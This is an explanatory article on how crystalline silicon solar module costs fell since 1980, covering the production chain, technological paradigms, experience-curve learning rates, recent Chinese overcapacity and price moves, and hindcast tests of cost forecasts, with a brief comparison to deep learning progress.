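# Solar photovoltaic cost declines within crystalline silicon, and the comparison with deep learning

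## How a silicon solar module is made, and what counts as a new technology

A solar photovoltaic module is a flat panel that turns sunlight directly into electricity. In almost every module on sale, thin wafers of crystalline silicon sit behind a sheet of glass, and metal contacts carry off the current. To make the wafers, manufacturers grow silicon as a single crystal or cast it as a block of many crystals, then slice it. Crystalline silicon accounted for about 98% of world photovoltaic production in 2024, according to Fraunhofer ISE's *Photovoltaics Report* (2025), a compilation of market data by a German solar research institute.

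An engineer from the 1970s would recognise today's solar modules, but they are now much cheaper. In 1980 a module cost about $29 per watt to make, in 2015 dollars, according to *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules* (Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik, 2018). In 2024 the average selling price was about $0.13 per watt. The first figure is a manufacturing cost, while the second is a selling price in 2024 dollars. But correcting for inflation would make the fall larger, and no plausible profit or loss margin explains a factor of more than two hundred.

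That record is hard to explain if long technological trends need a series of new paradigms, each taking over as the last one stops improving. A paradigm here means a working principle with its own materials and know-how. The same question arises in artificial intelligence. Deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data, has also improved for years, and people disagree about whether AI systems that automate research would have to invent its successor. If small improvements can sustain a long trend, these systems would not need to invent new paradigms for progress to continue.

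### From quartz to panel

Module production begins with quartz (silicon dioxide). A smelter heats it with carbon in an electric furnace, where the carbon removes the oxygen and leaves metallurgical silicon that is roughly 99% pure. This is still far too impure for a solar cell, because traces of metal trap electrons that should flow out as current. A chemical plant therefore turns the silicon into a gas, distils it, and lets it break down on hot rods, where very pure silicon, called polysilicon, builds up. Most of the cost of polysilicon is electricity and the plant itself. According to Fraunhofer ISE, each watt of module currently requires about 3.15 grams of metallurgical silicon, or 2.1 grams of polysilicon.

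To make an ingot, the manufacturer melts polysilicon in a crucible, dips a seed crystal into the melt and slowly draws it upward, so that silicon freezes onto the seed as a single crystal. Casting the melt in a mould is simpler, but it produces a block of many crystals, and cells made from it lose some current at the boundaries between them. Casting once had a large share of the market, but about 687 of the roughly 703 gigawatts of modules made in 2024 used single-crystal wafers. The costs at this step are the polysilicon, the crucible, the furnace and its electricity.

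A wire saw then cuts the ingot into wafers. Older saws ran a bare wire through an abrasive slurry, while current ones use a diamond-coated wire. Both turn part of an expensive crystal into dust. Kavlak and colleagues estimate that in 1980 only 20% of the silicon in an ingot ended up in wafers, which were each 500 micrometres thick. By 2012 the share was 45% and the thickness 180 micrometres. Wafers in 2024 were about 140 micrometres thick.

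These figures for wafer thickness, sawing losses, efficiency and breakage imply that a watt of module took roughly 97 grams of polysilicon in 1980, assuming that cells fill the whole panel. At the price of the time ($126 per kilogram in 2015 dollars), that much polysilicon cost about $12, or about two-fifths of the module's total cost. The same calculation for 2012 gives about 6.5 grams, costing 17 cents out of a total of $1.08. Fraunhofer ISE reports that usage fell from 16 grams per watt in 2004 to 2 grams in 2024, which is reasonably consistent with these estimates.

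To turn a wafer into a cell, the manufacturer gives its two sides different electrical properties. In the classic process, the wafer already contains a little boron, and the factory diffuses phosphorus into one face. An electric field forms where the two regions meet. Light frees electrons in the silicon, the field pushes them to one side, and metal contacts printed from silver and aluminium pastes collect them. A thin coating reduces reflection. Besides the wafer, the cell maker pays for the metals and processing chemicals. Manufacturers have changed the cell architecture, meaning the arrangement of layers and contacts, several times.

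In the final step, assembly, workers or machines solder the cells into strings, embed them in a transparent plastic between the glass and a protective backsheet, and add a frame, a junction box and cables. A typical panel in the model of Kavlak and colleagues has 72 cells. The amount needed of most of these materials grows with the panel's area, regardless of how much power it delivers.

Wafer, cell and module production all involve two kinds of expense: the cost of running a factory and the cost of waste. Running costs consist of electricity, labour, maintenance and the depreciation of machines. They fall per module as plants grow, and a typical plant's yearly output rose from 1 megawatt in 1980 to 1,000 megawatts in 2012. The scaling rule that Kavlak and colleagues use implies that each doubling of this output cuts running costs per module by about 17%. They also estimate that overall yield,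 the share of production that survives to be sold, rose from 75% to 95% over the same period. Breakage late in production is the most expensive, because when a cell cracks during assembly, all the spending on purifying, sawing and printing it is lost.

Materials, including silicon, made up 69% of module cost in 1980, 43% in 2001 and 65% in 2012, so the obvious place in the production chain to save money changed over time.

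### Price per watt

The industry quotes module prices per watt-peak. One watt-peak is one watt of output under standard test light, which delivers 1,000 watts to each square metre. A module with an efficiency of 8% turns 8% of the light energy falling on it into electricity, so it is rated at 80 watts-peak per square metre. In use, a module's average output over a day is much lower than its rating, but the test measures every module under the same conditions.

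It follows that

cost per watt = cost per square metre ÷ (1,000 × efficiency).

Cost per watt falls when a square metre of module gets cheaper to make or yields more power. The table shows both effects. The first three columns of figures use costs and efficiencies from Kavlak and colleagues, in 2015 dollars. The last uses the average selling price and average efficiency from Fraunhofer ISE, in current dollars. The two lower rows are calculated from the upper ones.

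| | 1980 | 2001 | 2012 | 2024 (price) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dollars per watt | 29.07 | 4.08 | 1.08 | 0.13 |
| Module efficiency | 8% | 13% | 15.2% | 22% |
| Watts per square metre | 80 | 130 | 152 | 220 |
| Dollars per square metre | about 2,330 | 530 | 164 | 29 |

Power per square metre rose less than threefold, while the cost of a square metre fell about eightyfold. These figures don't separate the contribution of scientists who raised efficiency from that of factory engineers who cut costs, because a better cell process may add cost per square metre and still lower the cost per watt. Higher efficiency also spreads every other expense, including the glass, the frame and the wages, over more watts. If the 2012 module had reached 22% efficiency with no other change, its cost would have dropped from $1.08 to about $0.75 per watt.

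Larger wafers also lower the cost per square metre, because a machine that handles one wafer at a time costs about the same to run whatever the wafer's size. The typical wafer grew from 90 square centimetres in 1980 to 243 in 2012.

Manufacturers could make wafers thinner and larger and reduce dust and breakages without a new idea about how to turn light into current. That doesn't show there were enough such changes to keep costs falling for this long, and the best-known general account of technological progress suggests they should have run out.

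### The stacked S-curve

That account starts from a curve that Richard Foster, a management consultant, popularized in a 1986 book. The curve plots a technology's performance against the effort put into it, and it looks like a stretched letter S. Progress is slow at first because nobody yet knows which variables matter. It speeds up once engineers find them, then slows as the technology nears a physical limit and each further gain takes more work. On this view, research productivity rises and then declines within any given physical architecture. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare illustrate the limits with sailing ships, which depend on the power of the wind, and copper wire, which can carry only so much. In another case from the slides, a process for making phthalic anhydride, an ingredient of plastics, from naphthalene eventually stopped improving altogether.

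A single S-curve eventually flattens, so a trend that lasts for many decades needs several. As the old technology levels off, a rival based on a different principle is still in the early part of its own curve. The rival usually starts out worse, but if it has a higher limit, it overtakes the old technology, the industry switches to it, and the overall trend continues. Over a long enough period, the successive curves can look like one smooth line. Steelmaking, for example, moved from the crucible to the Bessemer converter to the basic oxygen furnace.

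If every long trend works like this, solar modules should have either stopped improving or changed paradigm at some point since the 1970s. But the S-curve is hard to use as a test, for two reasons.

A technology's position on its S-curve depends on what the vertical axis measures. Module efficiency has a hard ceiling and has risen less than threefold since 1980. Cost per watt also has a floor, but a technology may approach one limit well before the other. The MIT OpenCourseWare slides present the choice of measure as one of the questions the S-curve is useful for raising, and describe the curve as "not a magic forecasting tool".

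Foster's curve has effort on its horizontal axis, while most charts of technological progress have years. If the number of engineers and factories keeps growing, yearly progress can hold steady even as each unit of effort produces less. A straight line over time is therefore compatible with diminishing returns, as long as someone keeps paying for more effort.

The marketing scholars Ashish Sood and Gerard Tellis also challenged the S-curve itself on empirical grounds in 2005, arguing that a technology's performance tends to improve in steps with long flat stretches between them. Sood, James and colleagues (2012) followed this up in *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation* with a forecasting model called "Step And Wait", which they compared with Moore's law and other standard curves. If steps are common, a plateau is weak evidence that a technology has stopped improving for good,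 and a firm that abandons it for a newer one could be leaving too early. This makes the S-curve a less reliable guide to when a paradigm ends, but it does not show that paradigms last for ever, and it gives no particular reason to expect a decline as steady as solar's.

### What would count as a switch

All of this depends on telling a new technology from an improved old one. The usual terms come from the economist Giovanni Dosi, whose *Technological paradigms and technological trajectories* (1982) borrowed "paradigm" from Thomas Kuhn's history of science. *Technical Change and Industrial Dynamics as Evolutionary Processes* (Dosi and Nelson, 2009) describes a paradigm as a body of practice together with a shared understanding of which problems are worth solving, which scientific principles and technologies to use, and what counts as an improvement. In short, a technological paradigm is the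 shared working principle, materials and know-how that engineers work within as they make improvements, and a trajectory is the path those improvements follow.

Dosi and Nelson call any advance along an existing trajectory "normal", however large or fast, and reserve "radical" for innovations that go with a change of paradigm. A two-hundredfold fall in cost could therefore in principle be normal progress throughout, and we can't tell from its size whether a paradigm changed. They also treat falling costs with growing production as a fairly common feature of trajectories, and their definition doesn't require a trajectory to run out soon. The stacked S-curve account combines Dosi's classification of innovations with Foster's claim about exhaustion, but someone can accept the classification without accepting the claim.

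Their main worked example is the replacement of thermionic valves, the glass vacuum tubes of early radios and computers, by solid-state components such as transistors. This replacement changed what engineers were trying to improve. Engineers working on valves worried about heat loss, vacuum quality, size and reliability. With transistors, heat loss mattered less and miniaturisation mattered much more.

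The management scholars Michael Tushman and Philip Anderson studied how technological advances affect the skills of established firms. They focused on advances so large that no improvement in the older technology's scale, efficiency or design can keep it competitive. Some of these advances build on the firms' existing skills, while others destroy the value of those skills because the new technology needs abilities the firms lack. They tested the idea on airlines, cement and minicomputers, according to AcaWiki's *Technological discontinuities and organizational environments*, a summary of their 1986 article, and found no advances of the destructive kind in airlines. A technology can evidently change greatly while the people who ran the old version go on to run the new one.

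Together these works suggest three signs of a paradigm switch that an outsider could look for:

- The product comes to rely on a new working principle or a new material, as when a current that had crossed a vacuum began to flow through a solid crystal.
- Existing equipment and know-how lose their value. Firms scrap machines before they wear out, experienced engineers have to retrain, and newcomers displace the leaders.
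- The trend jumps or takes on a new slope, or engineers begin to track different measures of progress.

We can look for the same signs in the histories of solar cells and deep learning. In deep learning, the candidates for a new technology are new network designs and training methods rather than new materials.

The slope of the trend is the least reliable of these signs, at least where the record consists of prices. Kavlak and colleagues work with costs because prices include a mark-up that changes with competition and other market conditions. A sudden drop in price may mean only that too many factories opened at once. A real switch in technology can also leave the price trend unchanged if the new product sells at the going rate. Dosi and Nelson reproduce long-run charts of computing in which successive families of devices lie along what looks like a single sustained trend. Stacked technologies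 and a single long-lived paradigm would both be expected to produce a smooth line, so the smoothness of the solar record cannot show which account is correct.

Loss of equipment and know-how is better evidence, but it comes in degrees, since a factory may replace its saws and keep its furnaces. A change in the working principle is the most direct sign, but identifying one depends on how broadly a paradigm is defined. Dosi and Nelson give "the semiconductor paradigm" and "the internal combustion engine paradigm" as examples. By that standard, the silicon cells of 1980 and 2024 plainly belong to the same paradigm, and some of silicon's rivals might too, since they are also semiconductors. Someone who treated each cell architecture as a separate paradigm would count several switches over the same period and find the stacked account confirmed. The choice of definition can settle the argument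 before anyone looks at the evidence, and the only protection is to define paradigms equally broadly for solar and for whatever it is compared with.

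## Price records and the experience curve

In 1936 the aerospace engineer Theodore Wright reported that the cost of building an airplane fell by roughly the same percentage each time the total number built doubled. Researchers have since found this pattern in many other products and call it the experience curve or Wright's law. Richard Swanson, who founded the American panel maker SunPower, showed experience curves for solar modules at technical conferences for several years, and in late 2012 *The Economist* called the solar version Swanson's law.

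People usually state Swanson's law as a 20% fall in module prices for each doubling of cumulative shipments, the total wattage manufacturers have ever shipped. *The Economist*, as quoted in Canary Media's *Chart*, instead said that the cost of solar cells falls by 20% with each doubling of "global manufacturing capacity". A factory running at constant capacity adds to cumulative production every year but not to capacity, so the two versions can lead to different predictions. Swanson's own version uses cumulative production, and he regards it as a learning curve rather than a law.

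The formula is

P = P₀ × (Q ÷ Q₀)^(−b),

where P₀ and Q₀ are the price and the cumulative production at some starting date, P is the price once cumulative production has reached Q, and b is a constant that sets how steeply the price falls. If Q is twice Q₀, the price is 2^(−b) times what it was. The learning rate, the percentage fall per doubling, is therefore

learning rate = 1 − 2^(−b).

An exponent of 0.32 gives a learning rate of 20%. Taking logarithms of both sides turns the formula into a straight line with slope −b, so analysts plot these records on axes where each step is a factor of ten. Wright studied costs, but solar records consist almost entirely of prices because manufacturers rarely publish their costs.

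### The roadmap's price series

The solar industry publishes its own experience curve every year in the International Technology Roadmap for Photovoltaics. The current edition, the seventeenth, was prepared by 38 companies and research institutes and gives a learning rate of 26.0% for 1976 to 2025 (ITRPV, 2026). The previous two editions gave 25.8% and 24.9%. Manufacturers shipped 706 gigawatts of modules in 2025, bringing the cumulative total to 3,178 gigawatts, and the average price at the end of the year was about $0.09 per watt.

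These are year-end spot prices, which buyers pay for prompt delivery, and the roadmap adjusts them for consumer price inflation. Using year-end prices matters when prices move quickly. The roadmap gives about $0.08 per watt for the end of 2024, while Fraunhofer ISE gives an average selling price of $0.13 for that year. Prices fell during 2024, so a year-end figure would be lower than the annual average. Module prices also vary widely between countries. American buyers were paying well over $0.20 per watt in 2025, according to figures in *The PV Review, 2025* (2025), a summary of the year by the trade publication PV Tech.

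ITRPV describes the experience curve as approximately linear, apart from some bends around 100 megawatts, up to 3.1 gigawatts of cumulative shipments, which the industry reached at the end of 2003. Cumulative shipments have doubled ten times since then. The price deviated far from the line between 2003 and 2012, a period that included a polysilicon shortage, and again in 2016, in 2018, and during the steep falls of 2023 and 2024.

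A line fitted only to the years from 2006 to 2025 has a learning rate of 40.8%. This almost certainly overstates how fast the underlying cost fell, because the period starts at the end of the shortage, when modules were unusually expensive, and finishes in a glut, when they were unusually cheap. Any extrapolation depends on which of the two lines is used. From 9 cents, three more doublings would bring the price to 3.6 cents at the 26% rate and 1.9 cents at the 40.8% rate.

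### Why other studies give 20% or 23%

The familiar 20% learning rate comes from older data. Our World in Data's article *Learning curves* takes it from a 2013 review by de la Tour, Glachant and Ménière, who averaged the results of earlier studies and got 20.2%. Those studies predate the price falls of the following decade.

The same article checks the figure against its own data and gets 19.3%, but the calculation contains an error. Between 1976 and 2019 the price fell from $106.09 to $0.377 per watt, a factor of about 281, while installed capacity grew from 0.3 to 578,553 megawatts, or 20.9 doublings. The 20.9th root of 281 is 1.31, so each doubling divided the price by 1.31, a fall of 24%. The article instead puts 0.31 into the learning-rate formula as the exponent b, which should be about 0.39. Extending the calculation to the roadmap's figures for the end of 2025 gives about 26%, although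 this mixes two series with prices in dollars of different years. The longer period seems to account for most of the difference between the old estimates and the new one.

The estimated learning rate also depends on how the curve is fitted. The roadmap fits a line to price levels. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) instead estimates how much the logarithm of the price changes in a year for a given change in the logarithm of cumulative production. With 41 years of solar data, this method gives an exponent of 0.380, or a learning rate of 23%.

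Fitting a line to the levels assumes that each deviation is temporary, so a price that a glut has pushed below the line should climb back. In a model of yearly changes, deviations accumulate, so the lower price becomes the new starting point. When Lafond and colleagues fitted levels for the 51 products in their dataset, about half of the regressions showed a standard warning sign of spurious regression, in which two series appear related only because both have a trend.

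| Source | Period | Learning rate | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Our World in Data | studies up to 2013 | 20% | average of earlier estimates |
| Our World in Data, slip corrected | 1976–2019 | 24% | first and last points only |
| Lafond and colleagues | 41 years | 23% | yearly changes |
| ITRPV | 1976–2025 | 26% | line through year-end spot prices |
| ITRPV | 2006–2025 | 41% | line through year-end spot prices |

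It matters less whether analysts count modules installed or modules shipped, because the totals at the end of 2025 were 2,844 and 3,178 gigawatts, only about a sixth of a doubling apart. Our World in Data's *Solar photovoltaic module price* (2025) joins three price series: one from the energy researcher Gregory Nemet for 1975 to 2003, one from Doyne Farmer and François Lafond for 2004 to 2009, and prices for modules sold in Europe from 2010 onward. According to its notes, the European part uses a thin-film price until late 2013, so a chart that people often use to show the decline of crystalline silicon includes a few years of prices for a rival technology. This can't have much effect on a fall of more than 99%, but a bump in those years may not reflect a change in crystalline silicon prices.

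A difference of a few percentage points in the learning rate compounds over many doublings. After ten doublings, the price is 11% of its starting level at a learning rate of 20%, and 5% at 26%.

### A year in which the price rose

The price change in 2025 departed from the experience curve's prediction. Cumulative shipments rose from 2,472 to 3,178 gigawatts, a ratio of 1.286. The base-2 logarithm of that ratio is 0.36, so the year's shipments amounted to 0.36 of a doubling. With a learning rate of 26%, the price should have fallen by about 10% over the year (0.74^0.36 ≈ 0.90), from about 8 cents to a little over 7.

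The price rose by about a cent instead of falling. ITRPV puts the increase at 9%, which left the price about a fifth higher than the experience curve implied. A miss of that size isn't exceptional, since the typical yearly deviation for solar is about 15% in the model of Lafond and colleagues.

The explanation has more to do with the years before 2025, when Chinese companies built far more factories than the market needed. World module capacity was about 1,460 gigawatts at the end of 2025, twice what manufacturers shipped that year. Manufacturers had been cutting prices to keep their sales. Prices in 2024 and 2025 reached $0.07 to $0.09 per watt, less than the modules cost to make, according to estimates by the consultancy Wood Mackenzie that Shaw (2026) cites in *The factors shaping Chinese module prices*.

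Selling at a loss can make sense for a while because a manufacturer pays for its building and machines whether or not they run. It loses less by operating than by shutting down as long as the price covers its cash cost (materials, electricity, wages and other running expenses). Shaw adds that stopping production would have forced companies to write down the value of their factories sooner, and weaker firms might have become insolvent.

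China's top four module makers lost $1.54 billion in the first half of 2025, PV Tech reports. Jinko Solar, LONGi and JA Solar together shipped more than 100 gigawatts in those six months. If all three were among the four, the average loss was less than about 1.5 cents per watt. This estimate is crude because the companies have other products and expenses, but even a one-cent loss on a price of 8 or 9 cents would equal most of a year's expected price decline.

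Polysilicon producers' losses also made modules cheaper. The average price of polysilicon dropped from $32.70 per kilogram in February 2023 to $4.40 in May 2024. At about 2 grams per watt, the cost of the silicon in a module fell from 6.5 cents per watt to less than one. The cost of purifying silicon had not fallen sevenfold in those fifteen months. Daqo, a large polysilicon producer, had a gross margin of −65.8% in the first half of 2025, spending about $1.66 on production for every dollar of sales. Even an accurate record of module makers' costs would therefore have included a fall funded by their suppliers' losses.

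The price per watt also doesn't reflect how long a module lasts. In October 2025 Gaëtan Masson, of the International Energy Agency's photovoltaic programme, warned of an "epidemic" of module failures as manufacturers saved money on glass and testing. If modules became less durable during the price war, part of the measured price decline came from lower quality.

### The partial recovery of prices

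The Chinese government responded to the losses by trying to restrain competition. PV Tech's *ITRPV 2026* (2026), a report on the roadmap's launch, attributes the higher price at the end of 2025 mainly to Chinese energy market reforms that led to a freeze on new capacity.

Two further changes pushed prices up in 2026. From April, China stopped refunding 9% value-added tax on exported wafers, cells and modules, which made modules more expensive for foreign buyers without changing the cost of making them. The silver used in cell contacts also became more expensive, reaching a record $3,729 per kilogram in January 2026 and still costing $2,452 in June. TOPCon, now the most common cell architecture, needs about 10 milligrams of silver per watt, so silver cost about 3.7 cents per watt at the peak and 2.5 cents in June. The June figure is more than a quarter of the price of a whole module at the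 end of 2025. The higher silver price raised production costs for reasons unrelated to how much manufacturers had learned.

In January, Marius Mordal Bakke, an analyst at the research firm Rystad Energy, predicted that prices would rise until the tax change and then fall, possibly below cost again (PV Tech, *Rising Chinese module prices will be ‘short-term’, says Rystad Energy*, 2026). Regulators and companies tried to prevent sales below cost. In August, eight large polysilicon producers pledged not to sell any solar product below a calculated cost benchmark (Zhang, *Eight major polysilicon producers in China pledge to avoid below-cost sales*, 2026). By September, the government was introducing energy-consumption limits, as well as common accounting rules that would let officials tell when a company was selling at a loss. But polysilicon was still selling below its average production cost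 (Caixin Global, *China Moves to Rein In Solar Price War as Oversupply Batters Industry*, 2026).

So far Bakke has been partly right. On October 20 the benchmark price for TOPCon modules at Chinese ports was $0.107 per watt, and buyers could arrange 2027 deliveries at $0.105 to $0.106, according to pv magazine's *China solar module prices steady as proposed price floors meet skepticism* (2026). *China's TOPCon solar module export prices slip as makers clear low-efficiency stock* (2026) reports that the price slipped in mid-November as manufacturers sold off less efficient modules before a stricter standard took effect. Wafer prices were also falling, and at the start of December the Chinese price of one common size was back in its historical low range, according to pv magazine's *China wafer prices extend declines as year-end cash-flow pressure mounts* (2026).

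These prices are still higher than those of 2025. In Europe the cheapest type of module averaged €0.114 per watt in September 2026, according to PV Tech's *European PV module prices inch downwards in September* (2026), compared with €0.09 in November 2025. But manufacturers have little room for further cuts. In October the Shanghai Metals Market found that module prices were already close to most companies' cash cost (*Inventory Replenishment and High Production Pressure Cause Module Prices to Loosen Again*, 2026).

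If 2026 shipments match those of 2025, a 26% curve drawn from the end-2024 price would put modules below 7 cents by the end of 2026. The October price was more than 50% higher. This gap isn't evidence that experience has stopped reducing costs, because the curve starts from a price that was already below cost, but it shows that a few years of prices are a poor guide to the underlying trend. The long record is much less sensitive to recent prices. Doubling the end-2025 price would lower the learning rate between the first and last points from about 26% to about 24%, and the total fall since 1976 would still be more than 99.8%.

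### What a straight line can show

The experience curve would appear as a straight line on a log-log plot whether manufacturers learned to cut costs by making more modules or lower prices led them to make more. Cheap modules sell better, so a fall in price for any reason raises production. As a small example of how price affects sales, the end of the export tax refund made Chinese products more expensive abroad, and exports then fell from May to August, according to UA.News' *Chinese solar cell exports rose 21% in October* (2026). Some of that drop probably came from customers who had stocked up before April, but they too were responding to price.

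Lafond, Diana Greenwald and Farmer studied American military production in the Second World War because demand for it could not have depended on price. The army bought weapons because of the war, not because they had become cheap. According to Our World in Data's summary of the results, prices fell as production experience rose sharply, then fell more slowly once the war ended and demand shrank. This is good evidence that production can drive down costs, but we can't infer from it how much of the solar decline happened this way, since solar buyers do care about price.

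Costs might also fall over time regardless of how much the solar industry produces, since manufacturers can benefit from better machines, materials and scientific knowledge developed elsewhere. Lafond and colleagues discuss a study by Magee and co-workers (2016) that measured experience by yearly patent output. Costs fell exponentially even in fields where patent output did not grow exponentially. Lafond and colleagues also mention that growing sales may lead companies to expect a larger market and therefore spend more on research. In that case production would still matter, but the savings would come from research rather than manufacturing experience.

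Separating time from experience is difficult for a mathematical reason that Devendra Sahal pointed out in 1979. Suppose that price falls at a constant rate a, and cumulative production grows at a constant rate r:

P = P₀ e^(−at) and Q = Q₀ e^(rt).

The second equation gives t = ln(Q ÷ Q₀) ÷ r. Putting this into the first gives

P = P₀ × (Q ÷ Q₀)^(−a/r).

This is exactly Wright's law, with b = a/r, even though the derivation assumes no link between production and price. Any two exponential trends, one falling and one rising, produce a perfect experience curve. Cumulative sales of an unrelated product would work just as well on the horizontal axis if they had grown by a steady percentage each year.

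The solar figures match this closely. In the data of Lafond and colleagues, the logarithm of the price fell by an average of 0.121 a year, or about 11%, while the logarithm of cumulative production grew by 0.318, or about 37%. Dividing the first rate by the second gives 0.38, the same exponent they got by fitting the curve, so the exponent can be predicted from the two rates without assuming learning by doing.

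A fitted exponent can also be misleading when cumulative production grows slowly. For milk, the dataset uses a measure of performance in place of cost, which improved by 2% a year while cumulative production grew by 0.7% a year. The fitted exponent is 2.59, which would be a learning rate of 83%. The rate is this high because cumulative production takes about a century to double at that pace, so it is not evidence that dairy farmers learn several times faster than solar engineers.

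The two explanations are indistinguishable when production grows steadily, so telling them apart requires uneven growth. If experience drives costs, prices should fall faster when cumulative production grows faster. Cumulative production usually grows too smoothly for this test, because a single year's rise or fall in output is small compared with everything made before it. Solar is more useful than most products in the dataset because its growth varied considerably.

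The price records give only weak evidence that experience drives the price decline. A model in which the price falls by the same percentage every year leaves yearly deviations of about 0.153 in the logarithm of price, and using cumulative production instead reduces them only to 0.145. The published averages also allow a rough estimate of the exponent from year-to-year variation alone, with the long-run trends removed. It is again about 0.38, with a standard error of roughly 0.17. We would expect this result if experience were the main cause, and it would be somewhat surprising if experience had no effect. But a few unusual years could produce the same result, as could a common cause that sped up both production growth and price cuts in some periods.

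A mixture of the two explanations fits as well. If the price falls by c a year through time alone and also depends on experience with a true exponent β, the fitted exponent will be

b = β + c/r.

Suppose that 0.06 a year, half of solar's average decline, came from the passage of time rather than experience. The true exponent would then be about 0.19 and the true learning rate 12%, but the fitted curve would still show 23%. Lafond and colleagues acknowledge that using yearly changes doesn't solve this problem, because their model has no separate term for a steady trend.

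Whether experience or time causes the price decline hardly matters for predicting prices while the market keeps growing at its usual pace, but it matters a great deal to a government deciding whether buying more modules will make them cheaper, and to anyone asking what happens if growth stops. Shipments barely grew in 2025, from 703 to 706 gigawatts. If they stayed at 706 gigawatts a year for ten years, cumulative production would slightly more than triple. With an exponent of 0.38, the price would fall by about 36% if experience were the only cause. It would fall by about 70% if time were the only cause. After five years, the two predictions would differ by only about as much as the deviations that normally build up over that period, so it would take a long stretch of flat sales to show which was more accurate.

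## Tests of whether the curve predicts

A formula can fit past prices closely and still forecast badly. Researchers therefore test the experience curve with hindcasts, which are forecasts made using only the data available at some past date. For solar, a researcher might fit the curve to module prices from 1980 to 1985, forecast the price in every later year, and compare each forecast with the actual price. The researcher then repeats this with the starting date moved forward a year at a time. A 34-year price record yields 406 forecasts this way, but they overlap heavily, so they provide much less evidence than 406 independent tests would.

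The usual measure of error is the logarithm of the actual price minus the logarithm of the forecast. An error of 0.1 means the price was about 10% higher than forecast, and an error of 0.69 means it was twice the forecast.

### Time, experience or scale

In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) used hindcasts to compare six cost formulas across 62 technologies, each with 10 to 39 years of data. Wright's law predicts cost from cumulative production, and a second version adds a one-year lag. Their version of Moore's law, generalized from Gordon Moore's prediction about the number of transistors on a chip, assumes that cost falls by a constant percentage each year. Goddard's law uses only the current year's production, on the theory that economies of scale lower costs. The other two formulas combine cumulative production with either annual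 production or time.

Wright's law gave the best forecasts, and Moore's law was nearly as good. Goddard's law did worse at short horizons, so cumulative production seems to contain information that annual production lacks. But Goddard's law wasn't much worse overall, which suggests that economies of scale matter too. The differences between technologies were about ten times as large as the differences between formulas.

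The formula that combined time and experience fitted past data well, but its forecasts were so erratic that Nagy and colleagues left it out of their ranking. When production grows steadily, small irregularities in the data can cause large errors in the forecasts. Unfortunately, this is the formula one would want for separating the effects of time and experience.

Lafond and colleagues repeated the comparison between Wright's law and a plain time trend on their 51 products. They fitted each formula to five yearly changes and forecast up to 20 years ahead. They gave Wright's law the actual figures for later production, which a real forecaster would not have, and it still only slightly outperformed the time trend.

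An earlier study by Alberth (2008) found experience curves far better than time trends. Alberth measured forecast horizons in doublings of production, while Lafond and colleagues used years, which may explain part of the disagreement. Farmer is an author of both larger studies, so their agreement isn't fully independent confirmation.

### How large the errors should be

Planners need to know how far to trust a forecast, as well as which formula forecasts best. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) calculated how quickly the errors of a time-trend forecast should grow, and tested the result against 6,391 hindcasts for 53 technologies. In their model, as in that of Lafond and colleagues, random yearly shocks accumulate, so errors grow with the forecast horizon even if the forecaster knows the true trend.

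Farmer and Lafond's model predicted roughly how fast the errors grew, but only when it allowed for autocorrelation, the tendency of an unusually good or bad year to be followed by a similar one. Without autocorrelation, the model predicted squared errors only about half as large as those observed.

Lafond and colleagues derived a similar result for the experience curve. If cumulative production grows steadily, the variance of the forecast error is approximately

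V = σ² × (1 + ρ)² ÷ (1 + ρ²) × (τ + τ² ÷ n),

where σ is the typical yearly deviation in log price, ρ measures autocorrelation, τ is the number of years ahead, and n is the number of past yearly changes used to fit the curve. The τ inside the last bracket comes from future shocks. The τ² ÷ n comes from uncertainty about the slope, which compounds as the forecast extends.

For solar, σ is 0.145 and n is 40. Lafond and colleagues set ρ to 0.19, the average for their dataset, because most of the individual records are too short to give a reliable value. A ten-year forecast then has

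V = 0.0210 × 1.37 × (10 + 2.5) = 0.36.

The standard deviation is the square root of this, about 0.60. A 95% range extends 1.96 standard deviations either way, or 1.17 in log price, which is a factor of about 3.2 in price. The price could therefore plausibly end up anywhere from less than a third of the central forecast to more than three times the forecast. Future shocks account for four-fifths of the variance, so a longer price history wouldn't narrow the range much.

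The result is moderately sensitive to ρ. The ρ estimated from solar data alone is close to zero, which would reduce the factor from 3.2 to 2.7. The value of 0.63 that Farmer and Lafond needed to match their errors would raise it to 4.0.

If production keeps growing at its historical rate, the central forecast is that module prices will fall by 70% in ten years. Every outcome in the 95% range is a fall, but the size varies from about 3% to about 91%.

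### The solar forecasts and what happened

Farmer and Lafond started from a module price of $0.82 per watt in 2013 and forecast a continued decline of about 10% a year. They gave a 5% chance that modules would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013. Lafond and colleagues charted an experience-curve forecast to 2025, assuming that cumulative production would keep growing by about 37% a year.

The table applies each paper's parameters to the 2013 price. The actual prices are Fraunhofer ISE's average for 2024 and ITRPV's year-end price for 2025, both adjusted for an assumed 35% to 40% rise in general prices after 2013. The solar data used by Lafond and colleagues probably run slightly past 2013, so the experience curve's parameters would partly reflect prices from the period being forecast.

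| Cents per watt, 2013 dollars | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Time trend, central forecast | 27 | 25 |
| Time trend, 95% range | 6 to 124 | 5 to 123 |
| Experience curve, central forecast | 22 | 19 |
| Experience curve, 95% range | 6 to 75 | 5 to 71 |
| Actual price | about 10 | about 6.5 |

Both central forecasts were between two and four times the actual price. The price fell by almost 18% a year from 2013 to 2024, much faster than either paper forecast, but it stayed within the 95% ranges, near the bottom. This is only a weak success, because the top of the time-trend range is about twenty times the bottom and we have just one outcome to compare with it.

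Much of the forecast error may be recent. *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (Baumgärtner and Farmer, 2026) gives a typical module cost of 26 cents per watt for 2023, or about 23 cents in 2013 dollars, compared with 30 cents from the 2013 time trend. If that figure is comparable with the later ones, most of the error arose when overcapacity pushed prices below cost.

Faster deployment doesn't explain the gap. Installed capacity grew by about 30% a year from 2019 to 2025, slower than Lafond and colleagues assumed, so using actual production for those years would have raised the experience-curve forecast and made the error larger.

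Forecasts of the cost of solar electricity, which also includes installation and finance, may instead have been too low. Nagy and colleagues predicted that electricity from home systems would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected error range of 3 to 12 cents. Baumgärtner and Farmer report an average of 9.7 cents for 2022. The comparison is rough because their average counts every country equally and isn't specific to home systems.

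### Experts, agencies and climate models

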